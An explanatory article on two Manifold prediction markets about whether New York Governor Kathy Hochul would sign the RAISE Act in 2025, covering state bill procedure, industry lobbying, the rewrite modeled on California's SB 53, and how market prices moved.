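# Manifold markets on whether Governor Hochul would sign New York's RAISE Act

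## The bill, the governor's choices and the questions the markets asked

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on what will happen. In 2025 a few dozen of its users bet on a New York bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which set safety duties for companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. The state legislature passed the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite most of it based on SB 53, California's frontier-AI law adopted in September. Two Manifold markets on the bill both ended in its favour, one of them only after a dispute over whether the law was still the same bill. Following the dispute requires some knowledge of New York procedure and the exact wording of the two questions.

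State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored RAISE (S6953B in the Senate, A6453B in the Assembly). Bores wanted to make binding some of the voluntary commitments that large AI companies had made under President Biden and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He argued that the companies had not always kept them and would now have to do "even less than what they promised", Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. They would have to write a safety plan before releasing a model, review it every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Both chambers passed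 the bill on June 12, 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1, according to *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, from the bill tracker PRIA.

### From passage to signature

The legislature delivered RAISE to Hochul on December 9, six months after headlines had described it as on its way to her desk. *The Bill Passed*, by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, explains that the legislature formally presents each passed bill to the governor, but in practice the governor asks for bills in batches. Lawmakers pass 800 to 1,000 bills a year, and her staff want time to read them and hear from supporters and opponents. RAISE passed the Senate first, so it fell under Senate rules, which allow 45 days for delivery unless the sponsor asks to hold the bill. Sponsors typically hold bills until the governor calls for them. Simple bills tend to reach her early and contentious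 ones in December.

The state constitution, in the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014), gives the governor ten days from delivery, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) describes overrides as unheard of in Albany, even for bills that passed unanimously, so the 58–1 vote protected RAISE less than it might seem. Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills passed in 2025, about one in six, and almost exactly the same share in 2022.

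She can also do nothing, and accounts of the bill misstated what would happen then. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, warned that RAISE would die by pocket veto if Hochul let the deadline pass. A pocket veto is possible once the legislature has adjourned for good. The governor then has 30 days, and a bill she has not signed by the end of them dies. But the legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s. By the custom that Reinvent Albany reconstructed from past bills, the 30-day rule covers only bills delivered from December 22 to the end of the year. Any bill delivered earlier becomes law if she ignores it. A rival theory puts the cut-off at the point where fewer than ten countable days remain in the year, which is still well after December 9.

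So if Hochul had done nothing, RAISE would very probably have become law exactly as the legislature wrote it. Reinvent Albany could find no recent governor who had let a bill become law that way. If Hochul wanted changes, she had to win agreement to them or veto the bill before her deadline.

Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, gave December 20 as Hochul's deadline. City & State's *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025) gave Friday, December 19, for "nearly all" the bills on her desk. The dates can both be right. Under the state's rule for counting days, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Construction Law Section 20*, the day from which a period runs is left out. Day one for RAISE was therefore Wednesday, December 10, and because Sunday the 14th doesn't count, day ten was Saturday, December 20. Hochul signed it the day before. A bill delivered on Monday,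 December 8, would have been due on the 19th, and RAISE seems to have arrived just after the main batch. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* counted 161 bills on her desk at midday on December 9 and only five that she had yet to request, including RAISE.

### Signing a bill on a promise

Hochul used another option, which is to sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will soon pass a second bill changing the first. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) gives an invented example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but does not want to be seen vetoing it, so she signs it on condition that lawmakers raise the limit to $12,000 the next year. The $2,000 limit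 applies until lawmakers pass that change.

The governor, the leaders of both chambers and the bill's sponsors settle these deals in private. The deals are not legally binding, though Reinvent Albany knew of no promised amendment that had ever failed. The amendment has its own bill number, and its text becomes public only when a lawmaker introduces it, usually in the new year. Until then the public has only the governor's signing memo, which may leave out specifics. An amendment may correct a wrong cross-reference in the law or remove its main provisions.

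RAISE took this route. Hochul outlined the agreed changes in her memo and wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo. Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828* (2026). For the fourteen weeks in between, the enacted law was the text the legislature had passed in June.

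How often Hochul amends bills mattered to anyone betting on RAISE, but *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* gives two conflicting estimates, one bill in seven from a New York Focus report of January 2024 and one in three from Bores in December 2025. The 2025 figures favour the lower estimate. New York Focus counted 228 bills that Hochul either vetoed or amended. Subtracting the 140 vetoes leaves 88 amended bills, and City & State counted 713 signed, so she amended about one in eight of the bills she signed. Vetoes and amendments together make up 27 percent of all bills passed, which is closer to Bores's number, but it is unclear whether he was counting that way. He may also have had an earlier year in mind, since Hochul negotiated over more bills in 2024 than in 2025.

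I doubt either number was much use for this bill, though.

Both averages include hundreds of routine measures, but RAISE was a contested bill that reached the governor in December. City & State lists six prominent bills as signed, all with changes, which ranged from a one-year delay for a gas-hookup law to the rewriting of RAISE. For bills of that kind, some amendment was nearly certain. Its size was uncertain, and no published count separates small amendments from large ones.

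### How a Manifold market works

Manifold's currency is mana, written Ṁ, and new users get Ṁ1,000. Any user can post a question and write the terms for settling it. Others buy shares in the possible answers. When the question is settled, each share pays Ṁ1 if its answer is right and nothing otherwise, so a price of Ṁ0.63 corresponds to a 63 percent chance.

A stored copy of Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* shows "Has become law" at about 63 percent on August 2, 2025. At that price, 100 shares would have cost about Ṁ63 (slightly more in practice, because each purchase pushes the price up). The trader would receive Ṁ100 if the answer proved right, a profit of Ṁ37, and lose the Ṁ63 if it proved wrong. Someone who put the true chance at 75 percent would expect to gain Ṁ12 and so had a reason to buy. Someone who put it at 50 percent would expect to lose Ṁ13 and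 would do better to bet the other way. Trades in both directions move the price toward a rough average of what traders believe, with more weight on those who stake more.

The last step is resolution, when the user who created the market normally decides which answer was right. A price is therefore strictly a forecast of the creator's decision rather than of the event itself, though for most questions the difference hardly matters.

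### Two questions about one bill

That price comes from the status market, which Eric Neyman created. It had three possible outcomes: the legislature had not approved the bill, the legislature had approved it but it had not become law, or it had become law. The market would resolve to the furthest stage the bill reached by January 1, 2026. Neyman disregarded federal preemption, so if Hochul signed the bill and federal law then blocked it, the answer would still be "Has become law".

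Neyman also wrote that a RAISE Act watered down by amendments would still count, unless the changes made it "a fundamentally different bill". His example was TRAIGA, a Texas AI bill whose sponsor had replaced a broad first draft with a much narrower one. He apologised that this was not a clear-cut test, promised to judge case by case, and added, "I suspect that it won't end up being relevant." The same wording was still in Manifold's copy of December 6, days before Hochul's proposed rewrite became public.

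A user called B created the signing market, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025), which had a simpler test. It would resolve YES if the RAISE Act was "signed into law by the Governor by December 31, 2025", according to official announcements from the legislature or the governor's office. B noted that the bill's provisions might change but did not say that this would affect the resolution.

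They had already changed. B's summary of the bill lists independent audits and whistleblower protections, and Neyman's also mentions whistleblowers. Lawmakers removed both provisions before the June vote, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. These were two of the four things Bores had originally set out to require. Neither market creator treated the amended bill as a new one.

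These seem to have been the only two Manifold markets on the signing. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* links to no others, and its author searched the larger exchanges Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt and found none. Both Manifold markets were small, with 37 traders in the status market and 30 in the signing market.

Most of Hochul's possible choices would have resolved the two markets the same way. If she had vetoed RAISE, the status market would have resolved to "Approved by the legislature but has not become law" and the signing market to NO. The same is true of a friendly veto, like the one planned for the Medical Aid in Dying Act. Hochul backed that act in December 2025, but according to City & State, the version passed that year was to receive a technical veto so that she could sign a revised one in 2026. If RAISE had gone the same way, both markets would have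 counted it as a failure, even though its sponsors would have welcomed the outcome.

If Hochul had signed a weakened bill, the markets would also have resolved the same way, Neyman's to "Has become law" and B's to YES. Neyman's terms covered that case, and B's depended only on whether she signed.

If Hochul had let the ten days run out, RAISE would have become law without her signature. That would have met the test in Neyman's market but not the one in B's, if B's is read literally.

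The two markets could also diverge in the opposite direction if she signed a bill whose contents had been wholly replaced. B's market would resolve YES as long as the bill she signed was officially the RAISE Act. Neyman would have to decide whether it was still the same bill, and if he decided it wasn't, his terms left open which of the other two outcomes should win. Chapter amendments make this case stranger than the Texas one, because the governor signs the original text and the replacement follows months later. On January 1, the law in force on paper would therefore be the bill the legislature had passed, even if little of it was due to survive. Neyman's terms did not settle whether a promised amendment should count.

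## Lobbying and negotiation from June to December 2025

Both sides were campaigning before the legislature voted. In May 2025 the polling firm Beacon Research surveyed 1,002 registered New York voters online and found that 84 percent supported the RAISE Act and 8 percent opposed it. *NEW POLL* (Shelter 2025) reported the results as sponsored content on June 9. The article omitted the sponsor's name and the wording of the question. Shelter heads Beacon Research and has long worked for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee. The poll is decent evidence that voters liked the idea of safety tests for AI, but it could not show whether they preferred this bill to a milder one, which became the issue once California had enacted SB 53.

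On May 29, about thirty investors wrote to the leaders of both chambers. Their letter, in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), objected mainly to the yearly outside audits that the bill then required. They argued that there were too few qualified auditors, so audits would delay new models and favour large companies over startups. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before the June 12 vote, but the opposition continued.

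Governor Hochul gave some idea of her leaning on June 4, when she told Axios (2025) that she wanted to protect children but "not unnecessarily constrain what AI is all about". In the same interview she attacked a proposal in Congress to ban state AI rules for ten years.

### Arguments and advertising

Five days after the vote, the internet trade association NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that a patchwork of state laws would be unworkable for a technology that companies offer everywhere at once. Hedger also objected that the bill would punish developers for what criminals do with their models, and compared this to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. The letter called terms such as "unreasonable risk" too vague for a product with countless uses and warned that the uncertainty would drive research out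 of New York. It also argued that requiring companies to describe how they reduce the risk of catastrophe compels speech, which may breach the First Amendment.

On the same day, CCIA (2025), another trade association, asked Hochul to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, wrote to her that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today".

On liability, Bores drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which he said were the first to know that cigarettes cause cancer and went on selling them. Unlike the carmaker in NetChoice's comparison, which cannot know which driver will speed, the company Bores had in mind knows from its own tests that its product is dangerous. But the bill went further than his example, banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk, whether or not the company's tests had found one. NetChoice's complaint about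 vagueness is strongest against that ban.

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm and major AI investor Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned publicly for a veto. Its page *Protect New York's Tech Economy* argued that the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs counted spending over a company's whole life, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". That is an exaggeration, since most startups never train a large model. But a few well-funded ones do, and the choice between RAISE and California's law, SB 53, mattered a great deal to them. Most of SB 53 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which leaves out a lab that trains large models and sells nothing.

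By early October the group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Contracts with lobbying firms accounted for more than $250,000. Online advertising since June came to over $100,000:

- Almost $60,000 went on Google ads against RAISE, which appeared more than six million times.
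- Between $57,000 and $70,000 went on Facebook ads, which appeared about two million times.

The parts add up to more than $350,000, so either the total was a cautious estimate or the lobbying contracts covered some of the advertising. One contract did include online petitions and social media campaigns. The group was also fighting other New York bills, so it is unclear how much it spent on RAISE alone.

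Bores and Gounardes argued for the bill as a minimum standard. AI companies had made voluntary safety promises, but a company that has to meet quarterly profit targets or win over investors has a strong incentive to skip its own tests. A legal minimum also binds its competitors, so a company loses less by being careful. Both sponsors agreed with their opponents that a federal law would be better, but they did not expect Congress to pass one. Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". Some startups and investors also backed the bill, as did labour groups that Transformer did not name and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton.

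After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, opponents of the RAISE Act could ask for changes modeled on that law instead of a veto. In early October, people close to the process told Transformer that they thought a veto unlikely and feared the bill would be weakened instead. Tech:NYC, the New York tech industry's association, asked Hochul to move the bill closer to SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that in mid-November other groups were still pressing her to reject it.

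Hochul said little in public. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* lists an August remark about "seeking a balance" and a September one about how hard it is when states have different rules. She then added that many companies should be adopting such controls themselves.

### Fundraisers and a super PAC

In October Bores held a fundraiser for Hochul with the Buffalo lobbyist Jack O'Donnell, which raised about $250,000. The watchdog group LittleSis (2026) reviewed Hochul's campaign filings for July 2025 to January 2026. Fourteen of the donors it names work in AI safety or policy research, work at Anthropic or have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. They gave $195,000 in total, and seven of them each gave the legal maximum of $18,000. One gift of $7,000 came from an Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, who has the same name as the creator of the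 status market.

The industry's gifts in the same list are much smaller, totaling $40,500 from Meta and from executives and employees of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. LittleSis did not identify every donor, and its list does not link gifts to specific events.

Opponents of the bill held fundraisers too. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* in December that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway had recently held events for Hochul, but gave no totals. Conway had already opposed the bill publicly by signing the investors' letter in May.

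Another group, the super PAC Leading the Future, campaigned against Bores himself, who was running for Congress. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The group's backers, who include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, had pledged $100 million. It named Bores as its first target in November and released its first advertisement against him in the second week of December, claiming that RAISE "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The primary was more than six months away, which suggested to Lapowsky that the group may also have been trying to influence Hochul.

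### The last ten days

On Tuesday, December 9, the day she received the bill, Hochul sent lawmakers a redline that replaced the bill's entire text with SB 53's, almost word for word. Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer, citing two people who had seen the document. By December 11 a reporter had also viewed the proposed changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). The redline removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $1 million. A source described the governor's message as "take it or leave it," and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this version and a veto.

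On the evening of December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to list the most onerous ones within 90 days, but it cancelled no state law. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The list was to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which was close to NetChoice's last objection to RAISE. California's SB 53 also requires disclosures, so copying it would not have protected New York from a lawsuit, and the two states would have been defending much the same law.

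Tech:NYC (2025), which opposed the bill, argued in its December 12 newsletter that the order was a reason for New York to match California and so create "the de facto national standard". Gounardes, who supported the bill, responded to the order by writing on X that New York could lead on AI safety or give in to the companies behind Trump's policy.

That day more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media. In their letter, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped organise, they wrote that the bill would stop companies from releasing a model that encourages self-harm in minors. This overstated the bill's reach, since its ban concerned only "critical harm" on a mass scale.

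The talks had stalled, with Hochul treating the redline as her best offer and legislators unable to accept it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). On December 16, three people familiar with the negotiations still described her proposal as nearly the exact text of SB 53, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill to mirror* (2025). Bores told the station that conversations were continuing.

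Hochul and the legislators reached a deal within three days. She kept SB 53 as the base, and they won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, in place of the 15 days in her redline. They also got stricter wording on safety plans, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services. They lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and the threshold based on computing costs.

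Neither the sponsors nor City & State explained why Hochul made concessions, but her alternatives were poor. Without a deal, she would have had to veto an AI safety bill days after Trump's order or let it become law as the legislature had written it.

Hochul signed the bill on Friday, December 19, and nearly everyone involved said they were pleased. She called the law a "unified benchmark" for the leading tech states. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she said changes were needed because the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The sponsors compared the law with SB 53. Gounardes called it the strongest in the country, and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025), presumably comparing the law with the June bill, thanked Hochul for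 aligning it "largely with California's AI law".

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both told *The New York Times* it was good to have similar laws in two large states. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, preferred a federal standard but called the pair of laws "a big step in the right direction". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

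### Did lobbying cause the rewrite?

The bill's sponsors thought that industry pressure had influenced Hochul. Bores told *Rolling Stone* that he saw the super PAC's attack on him as "a message to the governor", a remark that Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely* repeats. One of the people who had seen the redline told Lapowsky that the super PAC had "scared" Hochul. Neither remark is strong evidence, because Bores was describing what the super PAC wanted and the anonymous source called the claim a "gut reaction".

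Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that campaign donations "have no impact on government decisions". This denial is weak evidence, because any governor's office would say the same whether or not it was true.

Dayen's case is based on timing, since Hochul proposed what the industry wanted within weeks of its fundraisers. But Bores's fundraiser also came before the redline. Some of Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul had let the bill linger to collect money from both sides. That is possible, but contentious bills usually reach her in December anyway, which is enough to explain the delay. The super PAC's first advertisement appeared in the same week as the redline, so it had little time to change her mind, but the PAC's threat in November could have done so.

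Hochul also had a reason for the redline that was unrelated to money or fear. She had voiced concern about constraining AI in June and about differing state rules in September. By October, California had finished a law that the main AI companies would have to follow from January 2026. The redline came two days before Trump's order, so the order cannot have prompted it, but the order was expected that week and Hochul acknowledged that it was part of her thinking.

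Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported that tech lobbyists won changes to the bill by arguing that state laws should match, so uniformity is hard to treat as a rival explanation to lobbying. According to Dayen, California's lawmakers had weakened SB 53 with input from OpenAI and other companies. Whatever her motive, Hochul brought the results of that earlier lobbying to New York by copying SB 53.

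According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's in talks with lawmakers, but Hochul's redline did not reflect those preferences. If that is right, Tech:NYC did not dictate the text. Hochul's staff may have wanted an exact copy of SB 53 for uniformity, or a low opening offer. The account does not rule out industry influence, because NetChoice and the American Innovators Network wanted the whole bill to fail. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky, and it was publicly asking for alignment with California.

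The groups that wanted a veto failed, although Hochul was generally willing to veto bills the industry disliked. In a statement dated the day she signed RAISE, Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for vetoing a health privacy bill. She seems to have wanted some AI safety law, and the industry's argument for matching California probably influenced her choice of law considerably. There is much weaker evidence that donations or the super PAC decided it.

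The spending figures do not settle the matter either. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said their opponents had spent "millions", far more than the American Innovators Network is known to have spent. Alphabet and Meta also lobbied on bills like RAISE, and the sponsors may have been counting the super PAC Leading the Future too. It had spent more than $7 million on advertisements against Bores by June 2026, according to Newsday (2026), but RAISE had been law for months by then.

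Bragg and Garber (2026) reported in *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule* that the governor's office has repeatedly refused requests for documents showing who hosts her fundraisers. Hochul also declined to join the state's matching-funds programme for her 2026 campaign. Candidates who join must give regulators the date and hosts of every fundraiser and the donations that came from it.

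## How the prices moved and what they implied

From August to October 2025, traders in both Manifold markets put the bill's chances at about 60 percent. The status market's price then rose to 80 percent in early December and fell to 43 percent by December 16, three days before Hochul signed. The table gives the known prices, which for the status market are those of the outcome "Has become law". Most come from stored copies of Manifold's pages, but the December 8 price comes from a LessWrong post and the signing market's last price comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page on an outside site that tracks markets. Volume is the total mana traded by each date. The Brier score measures a forecast's error, where zero is perfect and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25.

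| Market | Date | Price | Traders | Volume | Brier score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | August 2 | 63% | 19 | Ṁ31,000 | 0.14 | Manifold |
| Status | October 13 | 62% | 21 | Ṁ31,000 | 0.14 | Manifold |
| Status | December 6 | 70% | 26 | Ṁ51,000 | 0.09 | Manifold |
| Status | December 8 | 80% | – | – | 0.04 | LessWrong post |
| Status | December 16 | 43% | 32 | Ṁ66,000 | 0.32 | Manifold |
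| Status | Last price (resolved January 9) | 90% | 37 | Ṁ140,000 | 0.01 | Manifold |
| Signing | August 16 | 59% | 6 | Ṁ199 | 0.17 | Manifold |
| Signing | October 30 | 60% | 7 | Ṁ349 | 0.16 | Manifold |
| Signing | December 15 | 49% | 19 | Ṁ11,000 | 0.26 | Manifold |
| Signing | December 16 | 49% | 19 | Ṁ11,000 | 0.26 | Manifold |
| Signing | Last price (resolved January 4) | 96% | 30 | Ṁ52,000 | 0.00 | Accrue |

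The copies date from scattered days. Without the full trade history, it is unknown how the price moved between them, which day the December fall began, or whether 43 percent was the lowest price.

The signing market had little trading until November. Its total volume at the end of October was Ṁ349, about a third of the Ṁ1,000 that a new user gets for free. Manifold's yes-or-no markets normally open at 50 percent, so a few small bets may have been enough to move the price to 59 or 60.

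The status market was larger but just as quiet. Between August 2 and October 13, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in California and Transformer reported that insiders thought a veto of RAISE unlikely. The price fell by one point over that period. Hardly anyone was trading, as the volume, rounded to the nearest thousand, did not change, so the small price move doesn't show that traders had weighed the news and found it unimportant.

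The final volumes are also misleading. More than half of the status market's trading, and about four fifths of the signing market's, came after December 16. Some of that trading took place while the outcome was still uncertain, but Hochul signed the bill on December 19, and from then on traders in the signing market were betting on a known result.

### The case for and against a signature

The simplest argument for signing was the size of the vote, which a trader raised in a third Manifold market, on whether New York would enact any AI safety or AI regulation bill in 2025. On June 8, four days before the legislature passed RAISE, that market stood at 24 percent, according to the list of related questions on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*. After the vote, the trader noted that the bill had passed 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate, and argued that its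 chances were "Definitely above 36", presumably the price at the time. By August 16 the price was 63 percent, according to a copy of Manifold's *Will there be a NY State AI Safety bill in 2025?*, and it was the same in mid-September.

*RTFB*, a June 2025 reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi, broke the vote down by party. All 95 Assembly Democrats who voted were in favour, as were all 21 Republican senators. Only the Assembly's Republicans split, 24 to 22. A veto would have set Hochul against almost every legislator in her own party.

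Hochul often vetoes bills that passed by wide margins. New York Focus counted about 60 unanimously passed bills among her 2025 vetoes. Her overall record was a better reason than RAISE's margin to expect a signature, since she vetoes only about one bill in six. A contested bill like RAISE is more likely to be vetoed than the average bill, but a trader who knew nothing else about it would still have started well above 60 percent.

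SB 53 gave optimists a second argument. Gounardes and Bores made it the day Newsom signed, saying in a New York State Senate statement, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), that the California law proved safeguards were "both necessary and possible". A Democratic governor with far more of the AI industry in his state had accepted a frontier-AI law, so Hochul would not be taking the risk alone. SB 53 also gave her a milder text to copy. For most of the autumn, that possibility did not matter to holders of "Has become law" shares, because Neyman's terms counted a weakened bill as a success.

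Traders who bet on the bill could also lose their stake if Hochul signed it too late. Transformer's sources expected her to sign "by early January", but both markets only covered signatures through the end of December. Until the legislature delivered RAISE to her on December 9, even a trader who was certain that she would eventually sign had reason to pay less than full price. Delivery gave her ten days to act, which removed most of that risk.

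Pessimists had a recent precedent in SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of AI models costing over $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophic harm. The California legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by industry. In June 2025, MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* pointed to that history and warned that RAISE might have "a long road" to a signature. A trader who bought Ṁ50 of YES in the signing market also called RAISE "like SB 1047 but in New York", but gave the comparison as a reason to pay attention to the bill.

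RAISE and SB 1047 had similar cost thresholds, and thezvi complained that opponents were making the same false claims about both. One, from the Chamber of Progress, was that RAISE was "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", though the bill would have affected almost none of them. But SB 1047 was one decision by another governor, who had since signed a frontier-AI law. Newsom also had to take or reject SB 1047 as it stood, and it took him another year to get a version he liked, whereas Hochul could sign RAISE and have it rewritten through a chapter amendment. So the precedent gave more reason to expect a weaker law in New York than to expect no law.

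The lobbying was also weak evidence that Hochul would not sign. Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought a bill of his two years earlier. That earlier bill became law. The RAISE Act's late delivery to Hochul was even weaker evidence, because late delivery is normal for contentious bills.

Most of the pessimists' evidence therefore pointed to amendment, which would still have counted as a yes in both markets. Given what was public in early December, 80 percent is easier to defend than 60. Thezvi quoted a June estimate from o3-pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, that also totaled 80 percent, with a 65 percent chance that RAISE would become law as written and a 15 percent chance that it would do so with chapter amendments. Thezvi gave the Manifold price alongside it as 57 percent. The model's total held up better than its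 breakdown, because Hochul signed the bill with chapter amendments, the less likely route in the estimate.

### Why the prices fell in December

The status market stood at 80 percent on December 8. The next day Hochul sent lawmakers her redline, which Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11. Five days later the price was 43 percent.

Some traders probably feared that the talks would fail. Lapowsky wrote that, according to her sources, striking out the whole text days before the deadline did "not bode well" for negotiations. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) aptly compared the talks to a game in which each side holds out hoping the other will swerve, and both lose if neither does. The sponsors had said that California's law should be a floor, and Hochul was offering them no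 more than that. If they refused, she could veto the bill.

The signing market is the best evidence for this fear. Its price was 60 percent at the end of October. A trader later bought a few shares at 71 percent, but by December 15 the price had fallen to 49 percent. Doubts about the rewrite cannot explain that fall, because the market's terms did not depend on what the bill contained.

A price of 49 percent looks too low even without hindsight. A governor who had settled on a veto had little reason to draft a replacement, and the redline was in effect an offer to sign. For RAISE to fail, legislators had to turn down the offer, Hochul had to refuse to improve it, and she then had to veto the bill. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the redline and a veto, so a refusal was possible, but a price below 50 percent implied that this whole sequence was more likely than not.

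Traders in the status market also feared that a rewritten bill would not count. On December 11 Neyman ruled that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count as the RAISE Act, and he sold Ṁ9,710 of his "Has become law" shares. A sale lowers the price whatever the seller's reasons. Total volume grew by only about Ṁ15,000 between December 6 and 16, so his sale may have made up nearly two thirds of the trading in those ten days.

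The prices of the other two outcomes don't help separate fear of a veto from fear of a rewrite, though they should. According to the market page's automatic summary of Neyman's ruling, a copy of SB 53 would resolve the market to "Not approved by the legislature". That outcome stood at 0.9 percent on December 16, up from 0.7 percent ten days earlier. Nearly all the probability that "Has become law" lost had gone to "Approved by the legislature but has not become law", which rose from 29 to 57 percent.

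Traders probably disregarded the summary's wording, because the legislature had plainly approved a bill in June and "has not become law" was the natural option for betting on any kind of failure. If they did follow the wording, the prices would mean that they feared a veto and hardly worried about a copy of SB 53.

Some of the trading had nothing to do with news. When a user called Bayesian pushed the price down in the signing market, Neyman asked whether something had happened. Bayesian knew of nothing and was going through inactive markets to "time decay them", since the year seemed to be ending.

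Time decay makes sense for events that could happen on any day. If a volcano has a 60 percent chance of erupting in the next two months, with the same risk every day, then after a month without an eruption the chance of one before the deadline falls to about 37 percent. But Hochul was always likely to decide in December, so a quiet November gave traders almost no information about whether she would sign. Neyman replied that she was expected to decide around Christmas. The reply appears next to a purchase of Ṁ2,000 of YES, almost six times that market's total trading volume through the end of October.

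Bayesian's trades alone cannot explain the 49 percent. The comments are undated but seem to run from newest to oldest. If so, Bayesian was selling before the trade at 71 percent, by which time the price had recovered, and something else pushed it down again. The exchange shows how easily one user could move this market without knowing anything about the bill.

### The gap between the two markets

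On December 16 the signing market stood at 49 percent and the status market at 43. In principle, the gap measures how worried traders were about the rewrite. If the prices are read as probabilities, there was a 49 percent chance that Hochul would sign and a 43 percent chance that she would sign a bill Neyman would accept as RAISE. Dividing 0.43 by 0.49 gives an 88 percent chance that the law would count if she signed, which leaves a 12 percent chance that it would not.

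A trader who thought 12 percent too low could have bet on the gap directly. A hundred YES shares in the signing market cost about Ṁ49, and a hundred shares against "Has become law" cost about Ṁ57, for a total of Ṁ106. If Hochul vetoed the bill, or if she signed it and it counted, one of the two bets would pay Ṁ100 and the trader would lose Ṁ6. If she signed and it did not count, both would pay, for a profit of Ṁ94. (If the bill became law without her signature, both would lose.)

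The 12 percent estimate is sensitive to small errors in the prices. If each price was wrong by three points, the true figures might have been 46 and 46, which would mean traders saw no risk from the rewrite, or 52 and 40, which would put the chance that a signed bill would not count at 23 percent. Errors of that size are likely in a market with 19 traders. The signing market's price and rounded volume were also the same on December 15 and 16, so its 49 percent may have been a day or more out of date.

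A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the signing price was accurate, when it was probably too low. If the real chance of a signature was 80 percent, a status price of 43 would imply a 46 percent chance that the signed bill would not count. That is nearly four times the first estimate, and it fits the news better, since Hochul's known offer was still the near-copy of SB 53 that Neyman had said he would not accept.

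### The forecast on Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open, a site where users submit probabilities instead of placing bets, asked a similar question. A stored page of its *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) shows a crowd forecast of 58.8 percent, up 27.67 points in 24 hours. A jump that large looks like a reaction to important news, such as a deal between Hochul and the legislature.

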